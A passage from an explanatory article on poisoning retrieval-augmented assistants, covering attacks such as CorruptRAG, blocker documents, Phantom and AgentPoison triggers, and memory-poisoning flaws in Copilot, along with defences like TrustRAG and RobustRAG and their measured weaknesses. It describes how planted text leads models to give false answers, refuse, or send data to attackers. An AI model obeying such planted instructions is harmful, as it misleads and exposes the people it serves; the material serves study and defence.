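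That tendency is useful in a company. If the supplier really does change banks, the notice should override the old invoices, and an assistant that ignored it would send money to a closed account. But a planted notice can have the same wording as a genuine one. Telling them apart requires evidence of who wrote each one, which the text can't provide.

Zhiyuan Chang and colleagues published another attack, AuthChain, in 2025. According to Korn, it is meant to make the planted document look more credible than competing sources, through a chain of supporting evidence and authoritative language, rather than discredit those sources, and it also competes with what the model learned in training. This would suit an attacker who doesn't know what the genuine documents contain.

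*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines both ideas. The planted text acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that made it obsolete, and names several institutions that supposedly endorse the new one. In the paper's example, the text supports a false film credit by citing newly catalogued studio contracts and the agreement of several film archives. The attacker's language model checks whether the text produces the wrong answer and, if it does not, revises it up to twice.

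ToxicRAG succeeded 86% to 91% of the time on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS-MARCO. Across the same three collections, AuthChain succeeded 53% to 83% of the time and PoisonedRAG with one planted text 22% to 46%. ToxicRAG did well on Natural Questions even though its planted text ranked first for only 47% of questions, compared with 90% for PoisonedRAG. A planted text only had to rank in the top five, and after that its content mattered more than its rank.

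The ranking of these attacks is less certain than it appears from the figures. Lu and colleagues ran each test once, on 100 questions, and may not have used the same questions for every attack. The four victim models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For Natural Questions, the researchers indexed only 115 to 127 of about 2.7 million genuine passages, so a planted text had hardly any competition for retrieval. MS-MARCO had 9,139 passages, and a planted text reached the model for only 66% of the questions. The attack succeeded on 61% to 63% of them, so most of its failures there probably happened because the planted text was not retrieved.

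Across these three studies, a single text from the black-box variant of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 30% to 69% of the Natural Questions targets. These rates can't be compared directly because the papers used different models, document stores and rules for counting a success. There is stronger evidence that texts that explained away the true answer usually had higher success rates than texts that only contradicted it, since this held within both comparisons.

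### One planted text against four designs

Most of these tests used standard RAG, in which the software retrieves once and the model answers once. Korn compared it with three other designs in a preprint of May 2026. All four used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, so differences in the results come from the way each system gathers and processes its texts:

- Standard RAG gives the model the ten best texts in a single prompt.
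- Agentic RAG lets the model search as often as it likes, rephrase its queries and open individual documents.
- MADAM-RAG, a debate system, assigns each of the ten texts to a separate agent. The agents answer, read one another's answers and revise their own, and a further model call combines the results.
- A recursive language model receives every passage from the articles that a broad search finds, typically about 2,600. It writes code to sort and compare them, and calls itself on selected parts.

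Korn began with the 3,452 test questions in Natural Questions and kept those for which the retriever returned a correct source among the first ten texts. He then removed questions whose intended wrong answer was also acceptable, which left 921. Each system answered these three times, once with a clean store, once with one plain false passage per question, and once with one text from the prose variant of CorruptRAG. Both kinds of planted text supported the same wrong answer.

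The attack success rates in the table cover the questions each system answered correctly with a clean store. The last two columns split CorruptRAG's advantage over the plain false passage into the percentage points due to retrieval and those due to persuasion.

| Design | Correct with a clean store | CorruptRAG success | Retrieval effect | Persuasion effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 92.0% | 81.9% | +18.0 | +32.2 |
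| Agentic RAG | 92.4% | 43.8% | +4.3 | +30.2 |
| Debate system | 56.6% | 45.5% | +19.5 | −1.8 |
| Recursive model | 91.5% | 24.4% | +0.2 | +8.2 |

Three designs with almost the same accuracy on a clean store differed by up to 57.5 points under attack. An ordinary accuracy test would have given a company no reason to choose one over another.

### Separating retrieval from persuasion

CorruptRAG could beat a plain false passage because the retriever returns it more often, or because it persuades the model more often once it arrives. In standard RAG the retriever returned the CorruptRAG text for nearly every question, but the plain passage for only about 61.5%. To separate the two causes, Korn took the questions for which the retriever had returned both texts in their respective runs. On this set, Q∩,

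persuasion effect = ASR_CorruptRAG(Q∩) − ASR_plain(Q∩),

retrieval effect = (ASR_CorruptRAG − ASR_plain) − persuasion effect,

where the rates in the brackets cover all 921 questions. For standard RAG the overall rates were 83.0% and 32.8%, a gap of 50.2 points. Persuasion accounted for 32.2 of them and retrieval for the other 18.0.

Persuasion accounted for the larger part of CorruptRAG's advantage in three of the four designs, so a company that only made its retriever harder to manipulate would leave most of that advantage in place. However, the split is less clean than the formulas suggest, because Korn's persuasion effect includes more than the claim that other sources are outdated. The CorruptRAG text also contains the question, which Zou and colleagues suspect helps persuade the model, and it may appear in a different position in the context. Korn calls the split observational and doesn't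 claim it proves a cause.

The plain false passage was also harmful. When the retriever returned it, standard RAG gave the false answer on 49.3% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 14.9% for agentic RAG. Korn treats this passage as a stand-in for honest mistakes, such as an outdated wiki page. He recommends agentic RAG for that problem because it was only moderately slower, with a median of 11.0 seconds per question compared with 6.4.

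Repeated searching helped less against CorruptRAG. When agentic RAG gave a wrong answer, 63% of its responses repeated some of the attack's language about outdated sources or newer data, compared with 34% for standard RAG. A clerk reading such a response would see the false account number and a reason to distrust the correct one.

### Hedged answers and the debate system

The debate system's results need particular care because, even with a clean store, it failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of the questions. It offered several possible answers to 29.6% and none to 11.7%. Korn ran the system on GPT-5-mini instead of the local models its designers used, and followed their published code where it differed from their paper. He warns that these choices may have weakened the system, so his results are poor evidence about debate in general.

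Korn counted an attack as successful if the response contained the wrong answer and did not settle on the correct one, so a response that listed both answers could count as a success. Across all 921 questions, CorruptRAG succeeded against the debate system 478 times, but only 14 responses were plainly wrong. Nearly all the other successful attacks must have produced responses that left the choice open.

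Agentic RAG and the recursive model gave almost the same number of plainly wrong answers, 270 and 269, or about 29% each. Attacks succeeded less often against the recursive model mainly because it hedged less and answered correctly more often. The clerk has reason to phone the supplier if a response gives two account numbers, but may go straight to payment if it gives a single false one. A company that mainly fears confident errors would therefore gain little by choosing the recursive model, which took a median of 79.5 seconds per question.

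It is also unclear why the recursive model resisted better. It received one planted text among about 2,600 passages, while standard RAG received one among ten, so the extra genuine evidence may have helped as much as the processing method. Korn could not give standard RAG the same passages because about 90% of these collections were too long for GPT-5-mini to read at once.

### How far the comparison reaches

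*Architecture Matters* is a preprint by a single author with no institutional affiliation. It covers one model, one set of questions and one kind of optimised attack. GPT-5-mini also decided which questions to exclude, without human review, and judged the responses. Its judgments matched human labels on 86.5% of a sample of 384 responses. About 1,070 questions passed the first filtering step and Korn excluded 229, which would leave about 841, but Korn reports 921 and does not explain the difference. If this is an error, it affects all four designs equally and is unlikely to change their order.

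The model may also have learned many of the answers in training, since the questions concern facts in Wikipedia, and that would have made the planted texts less effective. It can't have learned the furniture maker's supplier records that way, so attacks could succeed more often on questions about private documents. They could succeed more often still if the attacker wrote texts for a particular design, because Korn used the same texts against all four.

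A stronger model could have the opposite effect. Korn cites RAG Security Bench, a 2025 comparison of attacks and defences, in which systems based on Claude resisted poisoning markedly better than others. He tested the four designs on GPT-5-mini, the small version of a 2025 model, so his results don't show how they would compare with the stronger models of 2026. Anyone choosing a system now would need a later test on the model they intend to use, whether published or their own. Korn published his code and data, and the experiment cost him roughly $460, so a company could repeat it on its own documents.

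## Planted documents that block answers, wait for a trigger or enter memory

Some attackers want the assistant to give no answer rather than a false one. Suppose the furniture maker's sales manager asks the assistant what customers have complained about this year, and a delivery firm that often damages tables wants to keep her from finding out. She could check a false answer against the complaints, but she has nothing to check if the assistant replies that it lacks the information, and assistants often give that reply for innocent reasons.

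### Blocking an answer

In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) call this attack jamming and the planted text a blocker document. Their attacker can add one document, edit it repeatedly, and query the system. The attacker knows the victim's exact question but not which model or retriever the system uses. As in PoisonedRAG, the planted text opens with the question so that the retriever returns it. The rest of the text must make the model decline to answer, even though the other four retrieved texts are genuine.

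The researchers tried three ways to write this second part:

- An instruction tells the model to ignore the other texts and give a set refusal.
- A language model writes a passage implying that nobody knows the answer. For a question about who owns a hotel, GPT-4 wrote that the ownership was complex and often undisclosed.
- Software finds a string of 50 tokens by trial and error. At each step it tries 32 replacements for one token and asks the system the question with each version in the store. It keeps the version b that maximises Sim(E(A_b), E(R)), where A_b is the system's reply, R is the wanted refusal and E is the attacker's own embedding model.

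Shafran and colleagues tested these methods on six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using 100 questions each from Natural Questions and MS-MARCO. They counted only questions that the system had answered before the attack. The trial-and-error blockers stopped 28% to 73% of the answers, depending on the model, retriever, question set and type of refusal. The retriever returned over 97% of the blockers for the questions they targeted and none for any other question.

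The simple instruction often blocked more answers. With one of the two retrievers and a refusal that cited missing information, it stopped 73% to 87% of the Natural Questions answers. In the same setting, the trial-and-error blockers stopped 34% to 67% and GPT-4's passages stopped 20% to 53%. But an instruction works only if the model follows commands in retrieved text, and a filter for commands might catch it.

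The trial-and-error method would be slow against a real company. It took 160 steps on average, or about 5,000 versions of the document, and the system has to index each version before the attacker can test it. In the ConfusedPilot test, Copilot took at least 74 seconds to start using a planted document. At that rate, blocking one question would take more than four days.

Practising on another system would not help an attacker much, because Shafran and colleagues found that blockers made for one of the six models stopped at most 19% of another model's answers. When they ran the search directly against three larger commercial models, with ten questions each, the resulting blockers stopped three answers from GPT-4o-mini, three from Gemini 1.5 Flash and one from GPT-4o.

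Models that scored higher on an existing safety benchmark were more vulnerable to jamming. Shafran and colleagues suggest that these scores partly reflect a reluctance to give unsafe answers, and that the attack exploits this reluctance. A company that chose a more cautious model could therefore make its system easier to jam.

### Waiting for a trigger

A blocker affects one question, which the attacker has to predict. In *Phantom*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) designed a single passage that the retriever should return for any question containing a chosen word, and for no others. This trigger could be the name of a brand or a person.

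To build the passage P, the attacker takes ordinary questions q₁, …, qₙ, adds the trigger t to each, and searches for wording that minimises

L = (1/n) · Σⱼ [S(qⱼ, P) − S(qⱼ ⊕ t, P)],

where S is the retriever's score. L is low when P scores badly for the ordinary questions and well for the same questions with the trigger. This search is necessary because a passage that merely repeated the trigger never reached the model. A second search adds a string that gets the model to carry out a command, such as refusing to answer, disparaging a brand or emailing the retrieved texts to the attacker.

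Both searches use the parameters of the retriever and the model, which an attacker has only if both are public. Chaudhari and colleagues report that their texts also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They also attacked NVIDIA's Chat with RTX without knowing its design. That program answers questions from the files on a user's computer.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) targets agents that learn from stored examples. These agents store past requests paired with their solutions, retrieve the pairs most like a new request, and imitate them. The attacker adds pairs that match an ordinary request containing a trigger with a harmful action, such as deleting a patient's data.

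Here the attacker designs the trigger as well, by minimising

L_uni + λ · L_cpt, subject to L_tar ≤ η_tar and L_coh ≤ η_coh.

L_uni falls as the vectors of triggered requests move away from those of ordinary requests, and L_cpt falls as they move closer to each other. Minimizing both terms, balanced by the weight λ, places triggered requests in a separate region where the nearest stored examples are the planted ones. The two limits require that the model be likely to choose the harmful action and that the trigger read naturally within a request.

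Chen and colleagues tested a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent. Planted examples made up less than 0.1% of each agent's store. On average, the agents retrieved them in 82% of triggered requests, and the attack succeeded from end to end in 63% of them. Performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%. The paper's abstract gives an average success rate above 80%, but the 63% is a better guide to harm because it covers the whole attack.

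These attacks work only when a request contains the trigger. Phantom's victims supply it themselves when they mention the brand. An employee would be unlikely to type AgentPoison's trigger phrase by chance, so the attacker also needs a way to get it into requests, perhaps through a form that staff copy from. This makes AgentPoison harder to use against a company than its success rates suggest.

Ordinary testing misses both attacks because the retriever doesn't return the planted text for ordinary questions. If one question in 10,000 contains the trigger, a test with 500 random questions has about a 5% chance of including it. A tester could try every supplier and product name, which would catch some natural triggers but not an invented phrase. An employee might report a strange answer, but an investigator who rewords the question could drop the trigger and get a normal reply.

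### How one reading becomes a lasting source

Many assistants save notes about their users, such as a preferred writing style or a current project, and read them in later conversations. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning through agent memory, describes the process with two formulas:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t) and c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t).

After each session, the agent updates its memory from a record of that session. The record includes any hostile page the agent read, so the update can copy part of that page into memory as a note. Before each new session, the agent retrieves the notes relevant to the user's request. The attacker needs to tamper with only one session, because in later sessions the agent reads the note instead of the page.

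Deleting the original document removes it from the store when the index next updates, but a note saved in the assistant's memory can last until the user finds and deletes it. The assistant may also give the note more weight than it gave the document. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) warns that an assistant treats planted instructions in its memory as the user's own preferences.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) demonstrates that a web page can plant text in the memory of Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. The researchers hid an instruction in a web page and asked Copilot to summarise the page. Copilot saved the attacker's text to its memory and returned a normal summary. The saved text had no expiry date and remained after a password change. In one demonstration, it made Copilot describe a known software flaw as harmless.

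CoSnitch also includes a link that made Copilot run an attacker's request as soon as the victim clicked it, and a way to send out data from connected accounts such as Gmail. Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed them on 18 August 2026. Varonis found no sign that anyone had exploited them. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, Microsoft registered the chain of flaws as CVE-2026-24301, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10.

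In June 2026 Håkon Måløy disclosed a similar flaw in Copilot's web page summaries. iTnews reports that a hostile page could make Copilot save a memory that followed the user across web and work sessions, so text from a public site could influence help with company documents. Microsoft fixed the flaw for all customers, who did not need to do anything. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes other flaws in the business and consumer versions of Copilot, including a way to combine lasting memory with data theft. Microsoft has patched these under CVE-2026-24299.

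If several users share an agent's memory, an attacker may not need to plant a document. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user who only asks questions. The questions contain bridging steps, a line of reasoning that leads from the victim's likely subject to the attacker's preferred one. An added prompt gets the agent to produce this reasoning, and the attacker shortens the prompt over successive questions until it is gone. The agent then stores an ordinary-looking question with the harmful reasoning attached, and can retrieve it as an example when another user asks something similar. Keeping a separate memory for each user would block this attack, but would not stop a hostile page from writing to the agent's memory for the user who reads it.

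Memory is hard to supervise because assistants often save notes in the background, without a user's approval. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) explains that Microsoft 365 Copilot checks text for injected instructions before saving it, and checks whether explicit requests to save a memory match what the user wanted. Copilot also records memory changes in the company's audit log, so an investigator can look for a change made soon after an employee opened a suspicious document.

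### Attempts to plant recommendations

CoSnitch, MINJA and Måløy's attack are research demonstrations, but Microsoft's February report covers attempts by real businesses to influence assistants' memories. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. The companies typically put the prompts in buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a request to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source.

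These companies were trying to promote themselves, and one sold security products. Some inserted whole passages of advertising. Free software for building such buttons was marketed as a way to get more citations from AI systems.

The companies delivered the hostile request through a link, as in SearchLeak, rather than through a planted document. Microsoft counted attempts and did not report how many users clicked or how many assistants saved the text. It found that results varied between assistants and over time. Its example of a finance chief who buys from the wrong cloud provider is hypothetical. The report is good evidence that businesses will try to plant memories when it is easy, but it provides no evidence of how much money or trust anyone lost.

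### RAG Security Bench

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 attacks on the same set of tests, called RAG Security Bench. Seven attacks try to produce a chosen false answer, three block answers to questions known in advance, and three block answers to any question containing a trigger.

The researchers used five public collections of questions, with 100 target questions per collection for each class of attack, and averaged five runs. They also made two larger versions of each document store by adding more texts with the correct answer. The standard system used GPT-4o-mini and retrieved five texts. The table gives the success rates of nine attacks on Natural Questions. BadRAG, like Phantom, uses natural words as triggers.

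| Attack | Aim | Original store | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction, white-box | False answer | 97% | 14% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG, prose variant | False answer | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | False answer | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Blocking instruction | Refusal | 85% | 3% | 2% |
| Blocker written by a language model | Refusal | 87% | 5% | 4% |
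| Trial-and-error blocker | Refusal | 59% | 1% | 1% |
| AgentPoison | Refusal on trigger | 99% | 5% | 3% |
| BadRAG | Refusal on trigger | 35% | 1% | 1% |
| Phantom | Refusal on trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Phantom failed in the reproduction by Zhang, Xin and colleagues because the retriever never returned its text. They describe the reproduction as faithful, so either Phantom depends heavily on the original setup or some difference between the tests went unnoticed. AgentPoison's 99% result shows that triggered retrieval can work, at least when the attacker also designs the trigger.

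The extra correct texts weakened every successful attack, largely by keeping the planted texts from being retrieved. For the blocking instruction, F1, a measure of retrieval accuracy from 0 to 1, fell from 0.75 to 0.06 in the medium expansion. CorruptRAG's prose variant held up best, with success rates of 12% to 44% across the five largest stores. A company can benefit from this effect on subjects that many of its documents cover, but it can't rely on the effect for facts that few documents record, such as the timber supplier's account number.

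Zhang, Xin and colleagues also tested seven defences. The next table shows how often attacks still succeeded against them on the original Natural Questions store. AgentPoison is the only trigger attack included, because the other two were weak or failed even without a defence.

| Defence | False answers (7 attacks) | Blocking (3 attacks) | AgentPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51–97% | 59–87% | 99% |
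| Rewording the question | 60–96% | 55–97% | 48% |
| InstructRAG | 36–62% | 0–7% | 4% |
| AstuteRAG | 33–69% | 0–8% | 8% |
| RobustRAG | 23–31% | 11–53% | 49% |
| Filter for improbable text | 50–98% | 63–88% | 100% |
| Filter on vector length | 50–97% | 63–87% | 100% |
| TrustRAG | 3–6% | 0–1% | 2% |

InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, which change how the model uses retrieved texts, stopped nearly all the refusals but left many false answers. One likely reason is that a blocking document contains no competing answer, so a model that examines the other texts can still find the correct answer. The two filters, by contrast, made almost no difference.

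TrustRAG, which combines filtering with changes to how the system uses the texts, did best overall in each column of the table. But in the Phantom test, where no planted text reached the model, the system answered 99% of questions correctly without a defence and 82% with TrustRAG. A company would have to weigh that loss of accuracy against the attacks TrustRAG prevents.

### What carried over, and later tests

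Zhang, Xin and colleagues also tested the planted texts on six more advanced RAG frameworks, including systems that follow several retrieval paths, decide whether to retrieve, or retrieve repeatedly. Texts written for standard RAG still worked in many of them. FLARE resisted well because it skips retrieval when the model doesn't appear to need it. Skipping retrieval helps with facts the model learned in training, but the furniture maker's assistant has to retrieve the company's private records to answer questions about them.

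Attacks worked less well in multi-turn conversations, because the system rewrote the final question using the earlier ones and the new wording no longer matched the planted text. Systems that retrieve images along with text remained vulnerable, as did agents that learn from stored examples. Simple adaptations of PoisonedRAG and similar attacks worked on these agents about as well as AgentPoison.

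All ten language models in the benchmark were vulnerable, but Claude resisted attacks much better than the others, especially when the attacker wanted a false answer. The benchmark dates from May 2025 and includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, so its rates are not reliable estimates for the systems companies use now.

Later work has updated only parts of this evidence. Korn's comparison and the ToxicRAG tests, both from 2026, covered only false answers. *MemoryDojo* extends testing to memory that builds up over several sessions. None of these gives newer rates for blocker documents or Phantom's triggers. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, which covers work up to April 2026, 31 of the 64 attack papers deal with attacks on questions or records that the attacker does not know in advance, including triggered attacks. Only 2 of the 56 defence papers and 1 of the 15 evaluation papers do.

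## Detecting and outvoting planted documents

After the retriever returns a planted document, a system can still stop it before the model reads it. Some defences look for signs of tampering in the retrieved texts and remove the suspicious ones. Others limit how much any single text can change the answer, in case a planted one gets through. Neither kind can check the texts against the correct answer, because the system is retrieving the texts to find that answer.

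### Improbable wording

A language model gives each word in a text a probability based on the words before it. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the text as a whole. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, calculate it for a text R with |R| words as

f(R) = −(1/|R|) · Σᵢ log p(rᵢ | r₀, …, rᵢ₋₁).

Strictly, perplexity is the exponential of this average, but both rank texts in the same order. A string of random words scores higher than a plain sentence. A perplexity filter removes every text that scores above a threshold.

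Such a filter can catch blocker documents made of tokens that software found by trial and error. PoisonedRAG's false passages are harder to catch because a language model wrote them. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) note in *TRIS* that such passages are often more fluent than genuine web text. A company's genuine files, however, include parts lists and hurried notes that a language model may predict badly.

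Two tests on Natural Questions show how hard it is to choose a threshold for a perplexity filter. In the test by Cheng and colleagues, the filter removed 69.7% of the clean texts and still missed 40.7% of PoisonedRAG's texts. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) used a threshold that removed only 0.5% of the clean texts, and the filter missed every planted one.

Removing exact duplicates doesn't help either. Zou and colleagues found that it left PoisonedRAG's success rate unchanged, because the language model had worded each false passage differently.

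### RAGuard's three scores

Three published works use the name RAGuard. Here, RAGuard means the filter by Cheng and colleagues. *RAGuard* by Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) describes a different defence, which answers the question again with each retrieved text left out in turn, then removes the text whose absence most changes the answer or reduces the model's uncertainty. This takes six model calls for five texts, and its designers have not tested it against PoisonedRAG. The third RAGuard is a benchmark of misleading texts.

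Cheng and colleagues' filter starts by retrieving three times as many texts as the model will read, so that more genuine ones are available. It then takes advantage of the way PoisonedRAG joins a question to a false passage. If the two parts read differently, the text's halves should have different perplexities. RAGuard splits each text R into halves R_pre and R_post and calculates

PD(R) = f(R_pre) − f(R_post),

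PM(R) = max(f(R_pre), f(R_post)),

TS(R) = Sim(E(Q), E(R)).

PD is the difference between the two halves' scores, PM is the score of the less probable half, and TS is the similarity between the text and the question Q. RAGuard compares each score with those of 1,000 texts drawn at random from the store. It removes a text if PD falls in the highest or lowest 2.5%, or if PM or TS falls in the highest 2.5%. It then passes the best five remaining texts to the model.

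| Collection, under PoisonedRAG | Planted texts missed | Clean texts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| HotpotQA | 5.9% | 9.9% |
| MS-MARCO | 7.6% | 3.9% |

Combining the perplexity and similarity scores catches more planted texts than using either alone. On the same three collections, the perplexity scores alone missed 11% to 35% of the planted texts, and the similarity score alone missed 31% to 80%. Cheng and colleagues also tested more natural-sounding planted texts written by GPT-4 and by people, and RAGuard missed at most 6.7% of these on the three collections.

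The low false-positive rates reported are hard to reconcile with a similarity threshold taken from random texts. The 15 texts that best match a question should nearly all be closer to it than 97.5% of random texts are, so such a threshold would remove almost everything the retriever returned, including the genuine texts. The software that Cheng and colleagues tested probably sets the threshold in some other way.

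Their mathematical guarantee is also weak because it assumes that planted texts make up no larger a share of the retrieved texts than of the whole store. PoisonedRAG breaks this assumption, since five planted texts among 2.7 million can fill all five retrieved places.

### Texts that resemble one another

An attacker who plants five texts for one question will probably produce them all in the same way, so their vectors lie close together. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the strongest defence in RAG Security Bench, looks for such clusters. It divides the retrieved texts into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. It then measures how much wording the texts in a group share, and removes a group that is both tightly packed and similarly worded.

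The wording check keeps the filter from discarding genuine texts grouped with a single planted one, so clustering alone does little against an attacker who plants one text. With a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model on HotpotQA, a single PoisonedRAG text succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 54% with clustering.

A second stage brought this down to 13%. The model writes what it already knows about the question, compares that with the retrieved texts, and discards texts that conflict or are irrelevant. It then answers from whichever source seems more reliable. This works well for public facts. The same Mistral model answered 70% of the Natural Questions targets correctly without retrieval and 69% with it. The second stage would give much less protection to a question about the timber supplier's bank account, which the model is unlikely to know already.

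Genuine business documents can also form clusters. Twelve monthly invoices from one supplier share most of their wording, as do successive drafts of a contract. In Kumar and Sahaym's test on financial documents, their version of the clustering stage removed 66.5% of the clean texts. For encyclopedia text, Cheng and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 55% for TrustRAG on Natural Questions under attack, while Kumar and Sahaym measured 12% with TrustRAG's published code. The filter received different sets of texts in the two tests, which may explain some of the gap.

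### Texts that contradict one another

A planted account number conflicts with the genuine one, so a system can also look for disagreement among the retrieved texts. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer the question from each text separately. A smaller model then checks each pair of answers for contradictions. This produces a graph in which each text is a point, and a line joins two texts if their answers contradict each other.

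ReliabilityRAG searches this graph for the largest set of texts with no lines between them, known as a maximum independent set, and gives only those texts to the model. In the paper's example, two of the five texts are corrupt, and the sets {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5} tie for largest. The system chooses {1, 2, 3} because it favours texts that the search engine ranked higher. Checking every combination is practical for up to about 20 texts, or roughly a million sets.

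Shen and colleagues prove that the chosen set very likely contains no planted text when enough texts are retrieved. The proof assumes that at most a fifth are planted and that the smaller model rarely misjudges a pair. With eight genuine texts, for instance, the model must wrongly find a contradiction in fewer than 1 in 16 pairs of genuine texts. Contradictions among company records could exceed that limit even if the model makes no errors, because an old invoice and a new one may truly disagree.

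When the planted texts outnumber the useful genuine ones, the method can keep the planted texts and remove genuine ones. Kumar and Sahaym tested their own version on ten texts, up to five of them planted, a share well above the limit in the proof. The filter kept 93.5% of the planted texts and removed 45.8% of the clean ones, presumably because the planted texts agreed with one another.

### RobustRAG and the vote

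Suppose the assistant retrieves ten passages and answers the clerk's question from each one separately. Seven passages support the true account number, two support a false one and one supports neither. The true number wins by 7 votes to 2.

An attacker who replaces two of the seven with planted passages changes the count to 5 to 4, and the true number still wins. Replacing three changes it to 4 to 5, and the assistant gives the false number. Each switch costs the true answer a vote and gives the false answer one. With t true votes and f false votes, the true answer therefore survives s switches if

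t − s > f + s, or s < (t − f)/2.

In this case (7 − 2)/2 is 2.5, so the system can withstand two switches.

RobustRAG, introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), builds on this idea with a method called isolate-then-aggregate. The system divides the retrieved passages into groups of one or more, and the model answers from each group alone. A planted passage can then affect only its own group's answer. In ordinary RAG, it could discredit all the other passages, as in CorruptRAG, where the attacker describes them as outdated.

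Counting the answers is difficult because two answers can give the same fact in different words. RobustRAG has two ways around this:

- It extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. The model then writes a final answer from the common keywords, without reading the passages. Repeating a false name many times in one passage doesn't help the attacker, because each answer counts a keyword only once.
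- It combines the groups' predictions for each next word as the answer is being written. Every prediction is a probability between 0 and 1, so one group can shift the total only by a limited amount.

With these limits, Xiang and colleagues can calculate a certificate, which is a proof that the answer stays correct whatever the attacker writes. The certificate assumes a maximum number of planted passages, usually one in ten in their tests, and requires enough useful genuine passages to outnumber them. It holds even if the attacker knows the defence, the model, the documents and the question.

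On a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. Xiang and colleagues could certify its answers to 38% of the questions. Its other correct answers might also withstand an attack, but there is no proof that they would. In tests with PoisonedRAG and planted instructions, attack success rates fell from over 90% to about 10%. Certifying an answer requires knowing the correct one, so a company can certify answers to test questions but not each reply that the clerk receives.

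Isolation makes some questions harder to answer. If the clerk asks whether a payment matches an invoice, one passage may give the amount paid and another the amount due, and neither contains the answer. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with the Mistral model and no attack, RobustRAG's accuracy was 54% on HotpotQA, where many questions require two facts, compared with 78% for ordinary RAG. On Natural Questions it was 57%, compared with 69%. When Munir and colleagues required a majority for each keyword in a simplified version of RobustRAG, the attack succeeded on only 1% of HotpotQA questions, but the system answered only 5% correctly.

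Voting also treats each retrieved text as an independent source, so each chunk of one planted report may get its own vote. And the majority may support an outdated account number, because if the supplier really changes banks, seven old invoices will outvote the one genuine notice.

### RAGSentinel's consensus

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, look for a majority inside a language model, without comparing written answers. They use a separate open model, the surrogate, which can differ from the one that answers users. When a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. RAGSentinel records the surrogate's hidden state for the question alone, h₀, and for the question with each retrieved text, hᵢ. The shift

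δᵢ = hᵢ − h₀

represents the text's effect. The system drops the numbers that hardly change, limits unusually large shifts and subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic. The remaining vectors z₁, …, z_k should differ according to what each text claims.

RAGSentinel then finds their geometric median,

c = argmin over x of Σᵢ ‖x − zᵢ‖,

the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. A few extreme vectors can drag an ordinary average a long way, but they have limited influence on the geometric median as long as they are a minority. The system scores each text by how far its direction differs from the median's and from those of its nearest neighbours. It passes on at most half of the texts, rounded up, starting with the closest.

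The certificate guarantees that these texts include no planted ones under three assumptions:

- Fewer than half of the retrieved texts are planted.
- The vectors of the genuine texts point in similar directions and don't cancel out.
- Every planted text's vector is clearly separated from every genuine text's vector.

The certificate depends heavily on the last assumption, which a company can't check on a live question without already knowing which texts are planted. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that some false texts may not be separated in this way. Their certificate therefore gives less protection than RobustRAG's, which places no conditions on the wording of a planted passage. A notice that copies the style and most of the facts of a genuine supplier page would be a hard test of the separation. Quan and colleagues report low attack success rates on three collections, including against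 attackers who know the method but can't query the surrogate.

### The question inside the planted text

Most published results for these defences come from the same few attacks, and the way researchers construct the planted texts may make them unusually easy to detect. Kumar and Sahaym examine this problem in an October 2026 preprint. They surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences:

- In 8, the planted texts verifiably contained the target question, as PoisonedRAG's do.
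- In 5, the texts had a different giveaway, such as an unusual length or a passage repeated up to ten times.
- In 2, the texts contained neither the question nor one of these substitutes.
- For the other 6, the published material did not settle the matter.

Separately, 12 of the 21 papers reported no false-positive rate at the defence's operating threshold, so readers can't tell how many genuine texts the defence would remove to achieve its result.

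Kumar and Sahaym then deleted the question from the start of each of PoisonedRAG's texts for Natural Questions, leaving the false passage unchanged. In their store of 24,295 documents, the retriever still returned 93% of the shortened texts for the intended questions. They ran several filters on both the original and shortened texts. RAGDefender, like TrustRAG, looks for groups of similar texts. The last row is a simple check for the question's exact words, included for comparison.

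| Filter | Missed with question | Missed without question | Clean texts removed, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | 100% | 0.5%, 0.5% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5%, 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 0% | 7.0% | 14.9%, 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5%, 11.7% |
| Check for the question | 0% | 88.2% | 2.5%, 2.3% |

The share of planted texts that RAGuard missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. With the question in place, the simple check beat RAGuard on both kinds of error, so a high detection rate on such texts is poor evidence that a filter can recognise false content.

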